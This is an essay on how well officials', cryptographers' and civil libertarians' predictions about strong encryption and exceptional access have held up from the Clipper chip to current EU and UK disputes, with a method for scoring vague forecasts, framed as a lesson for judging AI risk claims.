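# How accurate were predictions of harm from strong encryption, and what they teach about AI risk claims

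## Strong encryption, the dispute over it, and how a prediction can be scored

Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the right key, a secret string of digits, can read it. Banks, hospitals, armies and the billions of people who send private messages by phone depend on it. It also prevents police from reading the data, even with a warrant. Since the early 1990s, officials have predicted that the spread of encryption would cripple investigations and let criminals and terrorists work unseen. Cryptographers, civil libertarians and technology companies have predicted that any built-in way around it would let in thieves and spies as well as police. Many of these predictions are now old enough to check. Their accuracy is also relevant to artificial intelligence, because forecasts of harm from AI often similarly predict damage from a technology's spread or from government restrictions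 on it.

### Who holds the key

A cipher is the method used to scramble a message. Most modern ciphers are public, and only the key is secret. Anyone who knows the cipher can try every possible key in turn, so security depends on how many keys there are. Each extra binary digit, or bit, in the key doubles that number. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values, and a computer that tests a billion of them a second can try them all in 18 minutes. The same computer would need about 38 million years for an 80-bit key. Strong encryption is scrambling that nobody without the key can undo by any feasible computation, and what is feasible changes as computers get faster.

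For the police, who holds the key often matters more than the strength of the cipher. When a phone loads a web page or sends an ordinary email, encryption protects the data in transit between the phone and the company's server, which then decrypts it. Someone tapping the cable can't read the email, but the company can, and a court can order the company to hand it over. The same is true of files that a company encrypts on its own disks while keeping the key. With device encryption, the owner's passcode unlocks the data stored on the phone or computer, and the manufacturer has no copy of the passcode to hand over.

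With end-to-end encryption, even the messaging provider cannot read messages, because only the sender and the recipient hold the keys. *SEEK* (2026), a cryptography paper on searching encrypted messages, describes the provider as handling only encrypted data. Investigators with a warrant can still get metadata from the provider, such as who contacted whom and when, but not the content of the messages.

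One conversation may pass through several of these arrangements. For example, two people exchange end-to-end encrypted messages, and then one of their phones copies the chat to a cloud backup whose key the cloud company holds. Police who obtain the backup have used a workaround, a way to get the evidence without breaking the cipher. Hacking the phone and guessing the passcode are also workarounds.

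Police use the term "going dark" for the loss of communications or data that the law entitles them to read. To address this, officials have often wanted exceptional access, which is any built-in means for them to read encrypted data with legal authority. Critics call it a backdoor. Its oldest form is key escrow, also known as key recovery, in which a third party keeps a copy of the key and releases it on a lawful request. A government can also order a company to keep its own ability to decrypt. A newer proposal, client-side scanning, leaves the cipher unchanged and has software on the phone check messages for illegal images before encrypting them. Long-time critics of exceptional access oppose that as well.

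### Three rounds of dispute

The NSA, the American agency that intercepts foreign communications, had tried to restrain public work on cryptography since the 1960s. The fight that made headlines began when AT&T prepared to sell a $1,295 device for encrypting telephone calls. *Security Is Not Enough* (Monteiro, 2026) recounts what followed. The alarmed NSA went to the incoming Clinton administration, which responded with the Clipper chip, a component that encrypted calls but left the keys in escrow with government agencies. Adoption was voluntary, and the government hoped to make the chip the standard by buying it in bulk. The Justice Department alone bought 9,000 devices. More than 50,000 people signed a petition against the plan, and American firms objected that foreign customers would not want a product that let the US government decrypt their communications. The plan failed, but officials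 such as FBI director Louis Freeh kept pressing Congress for access.

The dispute extended to export law. In practice, American companies could not sell products abroad with keys longer than 40 bits. Many preferred to make one product for every market, so the limit weakened encryption at home too. In a 1996 report commissioned by Congress, the National Research Council judged American policy inadequate for an information society. The United States also sought support for key escrow through the OECD, a group of rich countries, but only France and Britain backed it. The export controls ended in 1999, according to the abstract of a law article that Schneier (2026) posted in *End-to-End Encryption and “Going Dark”*.

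That article dates the next round to roughly 2010 to 2015. Valerie Caproni, the FBI's general counsel, told Congress in 2011 that officials were "going dark". In late 2014, after Edward Snowden's disclosures about NSA surveillance, Apple and Google said their phones would encrypt stored data by default, and WhatsApp began to introduce end-to-end encryption. Within a month of Apple's announcement, James Comey, then the FBI's director, warned in a speech of very serious consequences for law enforcement. In 2015 Brazilian courts ordered WhatsApp suspended.

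The best-known clash came after an attack in San Bernardino, California, in which 14 people died. The FBI had one attacker's iPhone and permission to search it, but the phone could erase its data after too many wrong passcodes. The government asked a court to order Apple to write and sign a version of its software without that safeguard. Apple refused and fought the order. In 2016 the FBI announced that a third party had helped it get into the phone, and the dispute ended without settling whether a court could force Apple to do this. Critics had meanwhile begun to describe the period as a "golden age of surveillance", since cloud companies could still read and hand over so much data.

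The current dispute is about end-to-end encryption and is active in several places, including the EU. In 2022 the European Commission proposed a regulation against child sexual abuse that would have covered the scanning of encrypted messages. The EU has since adopted a stopgap that lets services scan voluntarily until April 2028, though end-to-end encrypted apps are exempt, according to Euronews' *EU temporarily extends controversial chat-scanning regime until 2028* (2026). Rudl (2026) reported in *EU-Staaten und Parlament weiter uneins* that a sixth round of talks on the permanent rules ended without agreement on scanning private chats. By late November negotiators had provisionally left out end-to-end encrypted content, and the next session was set for 8 December, according to *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control* (2026).

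Britain went further and gave Apple a secret legal order, called a technical capability notice. The order was aimed at Advanced Data Protection, an optional setting under which only the user's own devices hold the keys to data in Apple's cloud. In February 2025 Apple withdrew the setting from British users. That August Tulsi Gabbard, then the US Director of National Intelligence, announced that Britain had dropped the demand, but within weeks the press reported a new order. The government would neither confirm nor deny any of this until 19 November 2026, when the tribunal hearing Apple's challenge ruled on the secrecy (Carmichael, Chamberlain and Johnson, 2026). *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice* (Martin, 2026) reports that the judges confirmed the notice without deciding whether it was lawful. The hearing on that question should come in the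 first half of 2027.

Mullin (2026) warns in *Congress Could Put Encrypted Messaging at Risk in Next Week's Defense Vote* that the annual US defence bill may include the STOP CSAM Act. His organisation, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, regards the act as a threat to anyone who uses encrypted messaging. Canada's Senate was considering a Lawful Access Act in September, and Kolaja and Maheshwari (2026) urged Europeans in *Open letter from European civil society organisations on encryption and privacy threats* to press for the removal of that act's surveillance mandates. Companies have also moved in different directions. Instagram dropped its optional end-to-end encryption from 8 May 2026, though Wicho (2026) notes in *Instagram se baja los pantalones y eliminará el cifrado* that the feature had been off by default and unavailable in many places.

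Historians date the rounds of the dispute differently. Monteiro cites Susan Landau, a scholar of encryption policy, who places the first conflict of the second round in 2003, when the FBI sought to extend wiretap rules to internet telephony. The choice of dates slightly affects scoring because it determines how long a warning had to come true.

### Turning a sentence into a checkable claim

A prediction that anyone can score has five parts: a claim about what will happen, a condition under which it will happen, a measure, a threshold on that measure, and a date. The last three are the resolution criteria. Most statements in the encryption dispute lack several of the five parts. Old forecasts in general have the same problem. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Muehlhauser (2019) tried to learn how accurate forecasts of ten years or more had been and concluded that past exercises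 could teach him little, largely because of vague wording, unstated confidence and missing data.

One of his examples is a 1980 forecast that the world's population would be 6.35 billion in 2000. Anyone can check that against the true figure of about 6.1 billion, though the verdict depends on how large a miss one allows. Another is a 1964 forecast that "reliable" weather forecasts would be in use between 1972 and 1988, which is harder to judge because no one can say what score counts as reliable.

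In the encryption dispute, Dorothy Denning, a computer scientist at Georgetown University, wrote in 1994 that if encryption came into widespread use, "this could seriously jeopardize law enforcement and the public safety". Elon University includes her statement in its archive of early predictions about the internet. Her sentence breaks down as follows.

| Part | What Denning's wording gives | What a scorer has to add |
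|---|---|---|
| Claim | Harm to law enforcement and public safety | Which harm: unreadable evidence, failed cases or more crime |
| Condition | Widespread use of encryption | What share of which devices or messages |
| Measure | None | A count that somebody publishes regularly |
| Threshold | "Seriously" | A number |
| Date | None | A period after the condition is met |

Filling the gaps in different ways produces different predictions. The first, about access, is that within ten years of the point at which most Americans' phones encrypt their data by default, police will be unable to read the content in at least a quarter of the wiretaps and phone searches that courts approve. The second, about results, is that over the same ten years, the share of murders that police solve will fall at least five percentage points below what it would otherwise have been. The third reads "could" and "jeopardize"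 in their weakest sense, so a handful of serious investigations lost to encryption would make it true. If police lose access to many messages but solve about as many murders using other evidence, the first prediction comes true and the second fails.

A scorer therefore has to write down every reasonable reading of a prediction before looking at the outcome. Otherwise Denning's supporters will choose the mildest reading and her opponents the harshest, and both will think they have been fair. Forecasters may also misremember what they meant. Lehner, Michelson and colleagues (2012) expect them to remember "fair chance" as meaning a low probability if the event didn't happen and a high one if it did (*Using inferred probabilities to measure the accuracy of imprecise forecasts*).

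Words for likelihood are just as vague. Lehner and colleagues cite research in which people took "likely" to mean any probability from 0.3 to 0.8. *Vague verbiage in forecasting* describes a training exercise about a 1961 plan to topple Fidel Castro, which American military chiefs had given a "fair chance" of success. Participants' estimates of the probability that phrase meant ranged from 15% to 75%.

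Nearly every important claim about encryption is a conditional forecast, of the form "if X is done, Y will follow", which can be scored only if X happens. Lehner and colleagues left such forecasts out, but doing that here would exclude most of the dispute, so the scorer has to check first whether X happened and then whether Y followed. Police warnings about the spread of strong encryption can be tested because it did spread. Many of the critics' gravest warnings cannot, because no government has put the whole public under key escrow for its phones and messages.

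The reading about murders is also hard to score because the words "what it would otherwise have been" refer to a counterfactual, the world without strong encryption. Crime may fall while encryption keeps it higher than it would have been, or rise for reasons unrelated to encryption. The trend alone can therefore settle a prediction about the trend, but not a prediction about encryption's effect on crime.

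### Five verdicts

Once the readings are fixed, each prediction gets one of five verdicts.

| Verdict | When it applies |
|---|---|
| Right | The condition held, and the claim came true on every reasonable reading within the time stated or implied |
| Right but much later than implied | The claim came true, but only after at least twice the time that the wording suggested |
| Partly right | One part of the claim came true and another failed, or reasonable readings give different answers |
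| Wrong | The condition held, the time ran out, and the claim failed on every reasonable reading |
| Cannot be scored | The condition never held, the time has not run out, no usable data exist, or the wording fits any outcome |

Predictions that come true late get their own verdict because calls for a law usually imply a deadline. If an official tells Congress that it must act now and the warning comes true twenty years later, the official was right about the tendency but wrong about the urgency.

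The verdict "cannot be scored" will come up often, even with a careful procedure. Lehner and colleagues took 237 forecast events from 14 documents on international politics. Several readers put a probability on each event from the text alone, and separate raters, who never saw the forecasts, judged what had happened. Only 187 events ended with a verdict. One forecast left without a verdict was that Turkey would eliminate a Kurdish militant group's safe haven in northern Iraq. Three readers gave it probabilities of 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3, and the two raters disagreed about whether it had come true.

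### When a forecast comes with a number

A forecaster who states a probability can be held to a finer standard. The usual one is the Brier score, the squared gap between the stated probability $p$ and the outcome $o$, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Over $N$ forecasts the score is the average:

$$\text{Brier score} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - o_i)^2$$

A lower score is better. Suppose a forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain. If it rains, the score is (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09, and if it stays dry, 0.7² = 0.49. A forecast of 50% scores 0.25 whether or not it rains. If it rains on seven of every ten days to which she gives a 70% chance, those forecasts are perfectly calibrated, meaning that her stated confidence matches how often the predictions come true, and her average score over those days is 0.21.

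A rival forecaster who says 60% for the same days averages 0.22. The gap is so small that it takes about 340 forecasts to tell the two apart with ordinary statistical confidence. The encryption dispute produced far fewer comparable forecasts, and its participants hardly ever gave numbers.

Scorers could supply the probabilities themselves, as Lehner's readers did. Spicer, in *Automating Arb's Big Three Report*, considers a Brier score inappropriate for predictions extracted from prose, though he thinks subjective grades can still be informative. His caution suits encryption better, because Lehner's documents were professional assessments that each made many unconditional forecasts, whereas a police chief's testimony may contain only two, both conditional and with no date for the predicted harm. For such statements, the assessment has to rely mainly on the verdicts.

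### Choosing which predictions to score

Anyone can make a camp look foolish by picking its worst predictions. Muehlhauser complains that most arguments about long-range forecasting work this way, with optimists listing forecasts that look prescient in hindsight and pessimists listing the failures. Researchers can guard against this by collecting predictions from archives and testimony before looking at outcomes, using the same rule for every camp. The rule names the sources in advance, includes every forward-looking statement in them, and keeps those that can't be scored in the total. Muehlhauser had the plan for his own follow-up study registered publicly beforehand, but the researchers still used a slightly different set of documents.

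Ready-made pools include Elon's archive and The Encryption Compendium, a project at the University of Colorado's law school that lists 22 documents under "Going Dark", from an FBI budget request to attacks on a bill that would have compelled decryption. Neither pool is neutral, because archivists keep what seems important to them. The Colorado list also includes an article with a headline about the FBI admitting to overblown claims. That is an outcome, so a scorer should set the article aside until the set of predictions is final.

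Anyone scoring these predictions in 2026 already knows how events turned out. The scorer can still set the thresholds before looking at the crime statistics and ask someone who has not seen the predictions to judge what happened.

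## What police and security officials predicted

American officials first based their case against strong encryption on the need for wiretaps. Dorothy Denning, the leading academic supporter of key escrow, presented that case in a February 1994 report that drew on public testimony and private conversations with FBI staff. Blasingame (1994) reposted the report in *D.Denning Reply*, commenting that Denning seemed to want a police state.

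Denning noted that American police can get a wiretap order only by showing that ordinary methods have failed, look unlikely to work or would be too dangerous. Courts granted 7,467 such orders from 1982 to 1991, which had led to 35,851 arrests by the end of 1991. Denning conceded that this was a small fraction of all arrests, but said wiretaps often caught the leaders of drug, organised-crime and terrorist groups. The FBI estimated that without wiretaps the war on drugs would be "substantially, if not totally, lost".

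The legal point is strong, but it doesn't support an estimate as sweeping as the FBI's, because police who lose a wiretap may still have other intrusive methods. Denning mentioned one, hiding a microphone in the suspect's home, but objected that it might invade privacy more than a wiretap.

She acknowledged that there were no "dead bodies" yet. But James Kallstrom, a former head of the FBI's engineering section, expected a "horror show" if encryption spread without giving police a way to access it. He said that telephone conversations were 99% of the issue. Two decades later, the FBI's most public fight over encryption was about data stored on a phone.

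### Why officials would not leave it to the market

One objection to key escrow was that criminals would avoid any product with a spare key. Officials replied that most criminals use whatever encryption comes with the product. Denning argued that most criminals would end up using escrow if it became the ordinary standard, because manufacturers would build encryption devices only for a large legal market and criminals must talk to outsiders, for example to rent a car or a flat.

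The Justice Department went further when Litt told a House subcommittee in March 1997 that key recovery would become the worldwide standard, and that even criminals would then have to use it because they need to deal with banks (Litt 1997, *Security and Freedom Through Encryption (SAFE) Act*). FBI director Louis Freeh was more careful, telling the Senate Judiciary Committee on 9 July 1997 that nobody expected key recovery to stop every criminal from using something else (Freeh 1997, *Statement of Louis J. Freeh, Director Federal Bureau of Investigation*).

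Freeh also explained why the market would not produce what the police needed. A company wants a spare key to its stored files because an employee may lose the key or hold it to ransom. It has much less reason to want one for phone calls, because it loses nothing if nobody can decrypt them afterwards, and only the police need to do so. His reasoning about incentives was sound. Denning (1997), in *Encryption Policy and Market Trends*, likewise found less demand for key recovery in products that protect only communications, although the oil company Shell used it for all its encrypted data.

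Nine days after his testimony, Freeh, Attorney General Janet Reno and six other agency heads wrote to Congress. They argued that leaving encryption to market forces would be like letting the market decide whether an unsafe airline should fly (Office of the Attorney General, 1997).

Some critics told the police to buy faster computers instead. Litt replied with an NSA estimate that a $30 million supercomputer would need about a year and 87 days to find one 56-bit key by trying them all. Court-approved surveillance had intercepted more than two million communications in 1995, and each would need its own search. The NSA's figure was for a general-purpose machine, but Denning cited a 1996 estimate by seven cryptographers that a machine built from custom chips could find a key in six minutes. Even at that speed, one machine would take about 23 years to find the keys to two million messages, so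 Litt was right that guessing keys could not replace key recovery for wiretaps.

### Freeh's warnings and his numbers

In March 1995 Freeh told the House Judiciary Committee that unless the encryption issue was resolved soon, criminals' phone conversations would become indecipherable to the police. After the Oklahoma City bombing that April, he complained to the Senate that the FBI had "no available means to read and understand" encrypted conversations on the internet, according to a magazine report in the Elon University archive.

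Freeh's best-known prediction comes from the July 1997 testimony, where he said that widespread encryption without key recovery "ultimately will devastate our ability to fight crime and prevent terrorism". In the same statement he said that police "soon may be unable" to carry out lawful searches. The joint letter repeated the first prediction almost word for word. In later testimony, quoted in the Federalist Society's *Encryption Technology*, Freeh said "will devastate" without "ultimately".

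He supported the warning with two sets of figures. Encryption had frustrated 5 of the FBI's court-approved intercepts in 1995 and 12 in 1996. Over three years, the number of computer cases "utilizing encryption and/or password protection" had risen from 20 to 140, or from 2% to 7% of cases with electronic evidence. The intercept figures count failures, though very few, while the computer figures count cases where investigators encountered either strong ciphers or ordinary passwords, many of which they could get past.

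Freeh and Litt's most famous examples turned out to be weak. Both cited Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer who spied for Moscow, and Ramzi Yousef, who stored plans to blow up airliners in encrypted files on his laptop. Denning and Baugh (1997) reported in *Statement Before the Senate Committee on the Judiciary* that investigators had got past the encryption in both cases, and that a court could have convicted Yousef on unencrypted evidence alone. Litt's better example was a hacking case in which encryption kept the government from learning the full extent of what the suspect had done.

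In February 2000 Freeh told the Senate that "53 new cases involved the use of encryption" in 1999 (Freeh 2000, *Cybercrime*). McCullagh (2000), in *Freeh says DoS attacks require FBI access to plaintext*, correctly reported these as cases in which suspects were using encryption, and quoted Freeh's remark that without access "we're going to be out of business". The Register's *Crypto must be controlled* misreported them as cases the FBI had lost because its technicians could not break the cipher. Freeh's written testimony gives no number of blocked cases. His 53 also can't be compared with the earlier 140 to measure a trend, because the FBI had evidently counted different things. Otherwise the problem would have shrunk by more than half while encryption was spreading, which is unlikely.

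A month later Freeh assured senators that the FBI was not asking for "extraordinary powers", according to the record of the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Cyber Attacks* (2001) hearing. After he left office, he spoke as if his prediction had come true. He testified that terrorists, drug traffickers and criminals had been able to exploit a "huge vulnerability", according to LinuxSecurity's *Former FBI chief takes on encryption*.

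### The Denning and Baugh survey

The FBI's examples could not show how often encryption defeated an investigation, because officials had picked them to illustrate the danger. In early 1997 Denning and William Baugh, a vice president of the defence contractor SAIC, tried to find out how often it did. The National Strategy Information Center, a Washington think tank, had invited them to study encryption in organised crime.

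Denning asked colleagues for help in an e-mail of 23 February, which Williams (1997) reposted in *Dorothy and the four Horseman*. She and Baugh sent a questionnaire to two mailing lists, one for investigators of high-tech crime and one on intelligence, and to many individual police officers and forensic specialists. Some recipients forwarded it. Denning and Baugh also questioned investigators at an FBI conference and talked informally with police contacts in the United States and abroad. They left out national security cases, where the information was secret.

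This method could collect cases but not measure how common they were. People who had struggled with encryption had more reason to reply, which would exaggerate the problem. But the missing secret cases might have included some of the worst failures.

To estimate the total, Denning and Baugh therefore started from the FBI's computer forensics team, which had found encryption in 5 to 6% of about 2,000 cases in 1996, or more than 100. They applied the 5% rate to their own estimate of all computer forensics cases and got 250 to 500 cases with encryption in the United States and 500 to 1,000 worldwide. The US figure implies 5,000 to 10,000 forensics cases a year. Their method also assumes that local police encountered encryption as often as the FBI did, which nobody had checked.

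They put annual growth at 50 to 100%. The upper figure matches a count at FBI headquarters that Denning had published in May, which rose from 2% of 350 cases in 1994 to 5–6% of 500 in 1996. That is roughly a fourfold rise in two years, but only from about 7 cases to between 25 and 30, which is a weak basis for predicting the national trend.

Encryption had not stopped most of the reported investigations. Police usually got the key from the suspect, found it on a disk, guessed the password or exploited a flaw elsewhere in the system. In other cases they relied on printed copies, witnesses, unencrypted files or hidden microphones. One company that recovered data for police and businesses reported success with 80 to 85% of common commercial software. Most investigators had not yet seen large organised-crime groups use encryption much.

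Encryption had blocked police in a few cases. It had derailed two investigations of intellectual property theft and one of counterfeiting. In another case, police could not read the electronic organizer of an 11-year-old boy who had killed himself after being sexually abused, and the investigation had been on hold for more than a year and a half. Even when police broke the encryption, it could delay a case by months or years and cost hundreds of thousands of dollars.

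Denning and Baugh expected police to succeed less often in the future. They predicted that vendors would fix the flaws in their products, that ordinary computers would come with strong encryption preinstalled, and that many criminals would use it. In September 1997 they told the Senate that police were seeing the start of what "could become a serious threat". In their published study (Denning and Baugh, 1998, in *Encryption and Evolving Technologies*), they also warned of failures to prevent attacks and to collect foreign intelligence.

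### Denning's change of mind

Denning was a committed supporter of escrow when she began the survey. In an early defence of the Clipper chip, archived by Elon University, she predicted that the risk of anyone stealing or misusing the keys would be "negligible". In Denning (1996), *The future of cryptography*, she disputed the "crypto-anarchists'" belief that unbreakable encryption would inevitably make governments crumble, arguing that industry was coming to accept key escrow.

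Her doubts became public around the start of June 1997. *Administration Supporter Having Second Thoughts On Encryption Plan* (Rodger, 1997) reported that she would no longer back government plans until their supporters showed that controls did more good than a free market. Rodger wrote that a recent report by cryptographers had shaken her confidence by arguing that giving governments spare keys would be far riskier than having no outside access. She told him she no longer knew which controls should go, and added, "I'm not sure that I ever knew."

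In *Declaration on Encryption Policy*, Denning (1997) disputed how people read the article, insisting on 6 June that her position "has not changed". She still supported voluntary key recovery and pilot projects to test it, and still worried about the long-term effect of encryption on the police. But she opposed restrictions on using encryption within the United States, and did not think criminals' current use of it justified compulsory key recovery.

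By the end of July she was saying herself that her views had changed. Garfinkel (1997), in *Encryption expert revises views*, reported that people had expected her study to call for tighter restrictions. Its only policy recommendation was that the government should collect data on the outcomes of cases as well as their number. She told Garfinkel she was, if anything, more uncertain than before about the right policy.

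Denning still predicted a growing threat from encryption, but she was no longer confident that escrow was the remedy. Her own survey had found little harm so far, and the cryptographers had persuaded her to take the risks of escrow more seriously. Her evidence is unusually valuable because she had gone looking for cases that would support the police.

### Comey and the locked phone

When Apple and Google announced that phones would encrypt their data by default, officials revived their argument and extended it to data stored on phones. In October 2014, *Going Dark* (Comey, 2014) described the difficulty of both intercepting live communications and reading stored data. A 1994 law required phone companies to build in a way for police to tap calls, but it did not cover most newer services. Under the new defaults, manufacturers would no longer be able to unlock phones for the police.

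Comey answered the main objections. He said that copies in the cloud would not include everything on a phone, and that the people with the most to hide would be the most likely to avoid the cloud. He said metadata shows who called whom but not what they said, and takes time to obtain. He argued that a suspect facing 30 years in prison would rather serve 30 days for contempt of court than reveal his passcode. He also called it a misperception that the FBI could guess the password or break into the phone. That was too sweeping, because in 2016 an outside party helped the FBI get into the San Bernardino attacker's iPhone.

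Comey supported his warning with cases in which evidence from phones had mattered. In Los Angeles, for example, text messages showed that a mother had caused her two-year-old daughter's death and that the father had known. Comey said that police had been able to read the phone in all these cases, so they show that phones hold valuable evidence, but not how often police would fail without it. He then warned that if locked devices became the norm, "homicide cases could be stalled, suspects could walk free", and child abuse might go undiscovered.

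Cyrus Vance, the Manhattan District Attorney, told senators in *Going Dark* (2015) that state courts handle more than 90% of American criminal cases, so the harm would fall mostly on local police rather than the FBI. His office's *Smartphone Encryption and Public Safety* (2015) reported that between 17 September 2014 and 1 October 2015 the office could not execute about 111 search warrants for phones because the devices ran Apple's new operating system. The cases included homicide, sex trafficking and the sexual abuse of a child.

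The office also explained in more detail than Comey why cloud copies were a poor substitute for the phone itself. Police may not know which cloud service a suspect uses. The suspect can easily turn off backups, and a phone seized before it reconnects to a network may hold evidence that exists nowhere else. Apple could not recover material that a user had deleted from its cloud, though investigators could sometimes recover it from the phone.

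In one of the office's examples, a man had filmed up women's skirts, and the passcode he gave the police did not work. Apple extracted two videos under a court order, and a jury saw them at his trial. Apple could not have done this under the new system, so the police would have lost that evidence. In another example, a prison inmate told a friend in a recorded call that his phone might have the new system by accident, and called this perhaps "another gift from God". Strong encryption might protect him even though he had not chosen it, as Denning and Baugh had predicted of criminals in general.

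The count of 111 doesn't show how many of those cases failed, though the office said it was reasonable to believe that the locked data would have been relevant in many of them. By November 2016 it counted 423 Apple devices and said the threat was "increasing rapidly", according to The Washington Times (2016). In its next report, the office complained that investigators increasingly had to rely on expensive "lawful hacking" and called such workarounds temporary, whereas in 2015 it had described the phones as effectively impregnable.

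### The lost tool and the harm inferred from it

Officials usually predicted that strong encryption would deprive investigators of a tool, and inferred from this that public safety would suffer. The two claims need separate evidence, and officials seldom said when either outcome would occur.

| Statement | Loss of a tool | Harm inferred from it | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Litt, March 1997 | Wiretaps and computer searches "nullified" | Harm to domestic security that "could be devastating" | None |
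| Freeh, July 1997 | Police unable to make lawful searches | Crime-fighting and the prevention of terrorism devastated | "Soon" for searches, "ultimately" for the rest |
| Office of the Attorney General, July 1997 | Wiretap orders and search warrants "ineffectual" | A crime or terrorist disaster that police could have prevented | None |
| Comey, October 2014 | Locked devices become the norm | Stalled homicide cases, suspects free, hidden child abuse | None |
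| Manhattan District Attorney's Office, November 2015 | About 111 warrants not executed | All American communities less safe | Already happening |

Nearly all the officials' numbers concern the loss of an investigative tool. To show that this loss would lead to more crime, they offered individual cases, and in most of the best-known ones the police had obtained the evidence. An unreadable phone leads to more crime only if police find no other evidence, the case fails as a result, and enough cases fail that offenders commit more crimes or other people lose their fear of arrest. Denning's point about wiretap law supports the first condition in the case of wiretaps, but officials gave little evidence for the other two.

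They had some excuse for not saying when the harm would arrive, because that depended on what companies sold and what Congress did, neither of which the FBI controlled. But officials and their allies did put dates on other predictions. Denning cited a business forecast that 60% of American companies would use encryption for confidentiality by 2000, up from 17% in 1995. Freeh told the Senate in February 2000 that the FBI would need 6,000 computer forensic examinations in 2001, compared with 1,900 in 1999.

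Denning and Baugh's growth rate of 50% to 100% a year is the closest thing to a dated forecast of trouble for the police. Starting from 250 to 500 American cases involving encryption in 1996, it implies between about 14,000 and 512,000 cases in 2006. Even a complete count in 2006 would have tested only how often police encountered encryption, because Denning and Baugh did not forecast how many of those cases would fail.

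## What cryptographers, civil libertarians and industry predicted

Many predictions by opponents of exceptional access were never tested because governments did not adopt the policies the opponents warned about.

The opponents made four cases. Cryptographers predicted that access systems would be insecure, civil libertarians feared for privacy, and technology companies feared for their sales. The cypherpunks, an activist movement that began in the late 1980s, expected and hoped that encryption would weaken governments. Some people belonged to several groups, such as John Gilmore, who co-wrote the cryptographers' best-known report after helping found both the Electronic Frontier Foundation and the Cypherpunks.

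### The cryptographers' case against spare keys

In May 1997 eleven cryptographers and computer scientists set out the argument that critics of exceptional access have relied on ever since. *The Risks of Key Recovery, Key Escrow, and Trusted Third-Party Encryption* (Abelson, Anderson et al., 1997) examined the American government's requirements for all access schemes rather than any particular scheme. The government wanted access without the user's knowledge to calls, messages and stored files, for nearly all encryption worldwide, within two hours of a request at any time of day. The paper argued that these requirements created the danger, so a better design could reduce it but not remove it.

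With ordinary encryption, the only way to reach the original text is through a key that the user controls. Key recovery adds a second way, which the user doesn't control and can't see, because police don't want suspects to know about it. That secrecy removes a check on misuse, since the owner of a key is the person most likely to notice when it is misused.

Key recovery also leaves a call exposed for longer. An encrypted phone call can use a key that both phones destroy when the call ends, after which nobody can decrypt a recording of it. Cryptographers call this forward secrecy. Under key recovery someone has to keep the key, and a thief who steals it years later can still decrypt a recording of the call.

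The stored keys would also attract attackers, because a company that holds keys for thousands of customers is worth attacking even if no single customer is. Each encrypted message would have to include information about where to find its key, which would guide attackers as well as police. Splitting every key between two companies would help, but it would at least double the cost of holding keys, and the companies would still have to put the halves back together quickly to meet the two-hour deadline.

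The expected scale made these problems worse. Abelson and colleagues expected that by 2000 a system of the kind the police wanted could involve thousands of products, thousands of key-holding organisations and hundreds of billions of keys for individual calls, files and web sessions. More than 17,000 police agencies in the United States alone might ask for keys. For each request, staff would have to check the officer's identity, the court order and the target. Abelson and colleagues thought staff would inevitably release the wrong key or fall for a fraudulent request at times.

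Simple arithmetic supports them. Suppose police had needed a separate key for each of the two million communications they intercepted in 1995, and the key holders had made one mistake in every 100,000 releases. The key holders would have released 20 wrong keys that year. A single key for everything a suspect sends would mean fewer releases, but each mistake would expose more. Abelson and colleagues described this trade-off without estimating the error rate or the damage, and their only figure for the total cost of a global system was "potentially many billions of dollars". Their argument shows that some failures would be nearly certain, but it doesn't show that they would do more harm than the crimes that key recovery might prevent.

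In a revised edition of *The Risks Of "Key Recovery," "Key Escrow," And "Trusted Third-Party" Encryption*, Abelson, Anderson and colleagues (1998) acknowledged that they had not asked whether key recovery would help the police, and wrote that its advocates had to show that the benefits outweighed the costs. They also answered the objection that companies were already building key recovery products. They replied that a business that fears losing its own files can keep a spare key in a bank safe, but police who want access within hours cannot use that method.

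Their main practical evidence was that even the NSA had made mistakes in designing the Clipper chip. One of the eleven, Matt Blaze, had found weaknesses in it in 1994, but the most famous one let users defeat the escrow and keep the police out. Monteiro notes that nobody ever found a flaw in Clipper that exposed encrypted data. So Clipper is good evidence that access systems are hard to build, but weaker evidence that they let thieves in.

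Two of the group's forecasts didn't depend on key recovery. First, the group estimated that the internet would have 100 million users by 2000. *Encryption and Globalization*, by the legal scholars Swire and Ahmad (2012), cites a later CIA figure of about 407 million. The error strengthens the argument about scale, because a key recovery system would have had to serve about four times as many people. Second, the group predicted that in an unregulated market many applications would come with strong encryption that users hardly noticed. This forecast can be tested against the record since export controls ended.

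### The same argument for phones and messaging apps

After Comey and the British prime minister, David Cameron, revived the demand for access, an enlarged group of 15 reconvened. In *Keys under doormats*, Abelson, Anderson and colleagues (2015) concluded that the damage would be even greater than in the 1990s, because people now relied far more on networks that were attacked daily. Companies would have to abandon forward secrecy, which had become good practice. Hundreds of thousands of developers would have to add and test access features, which are harder to test when police use them in secret.

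The group also asked whether a British developer whose messaging app had users in China would have to give the Chinese police access. Swire and Ahmad had called this the "least trusted country" problem, because once dozens of governments can demand access, data is only as safe as it is with the government that people trust least.

An obvious reply to the cryptographers is that companies already guard secrets that would be disastrous to lose. Apple, for instance, signs its software with its own cryptographic keys, and in the San Bernardino case the government wanted Apple to use them to sign a weakened version. Abelson and colleagues partly answered this by pointing out that security engineers normally keep such keys offline or divide them among several people, and that neither is practical when police need data quickly. The disagreement is therefore partly about speed. A system that took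 two weeks and needed several people's consent would be safer than the one the cryptographers analysed, but of little use to police looking for a kidnapped child.

Neither Comey nor Cameron had published technical requirements, so the group had to analyse its own best guess at what they wanted. That makes the 2015 forecast harder to score, because officials can say they never proposed that system, though they could have prevented this by describing one. The forecast also depended on a mandate for general access to phones and messaging apps, which neither country has imposed. Telephone networks offer a narrower test, because the 1994 wiretap law applied to them.

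Abelson and colleagues also cited a failed forecast by the FBI's Advanced Telephony Unit, which warned in 1992 that within three years no more than 40% of wiretaps would be intelligible, and that in the worst case all of them might be useless. This forecast was more exact than anything Freeh told Congress. But Congress passed the wiretap law within two years of the warning, so the forecast's failure doesn't show what would have happened without the law.

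### Scanning on the phone

By 2021 governments were promoting client-side scanning, in which software on the phone compares each picture with digital fingerprints of known illegal images or uses machine learning to recognise new ones. *Bugs in our Pockets* (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 2021) predicted that if every phone had such software, there would be "enormous pressure to expand its scope" beyond child abuse images.

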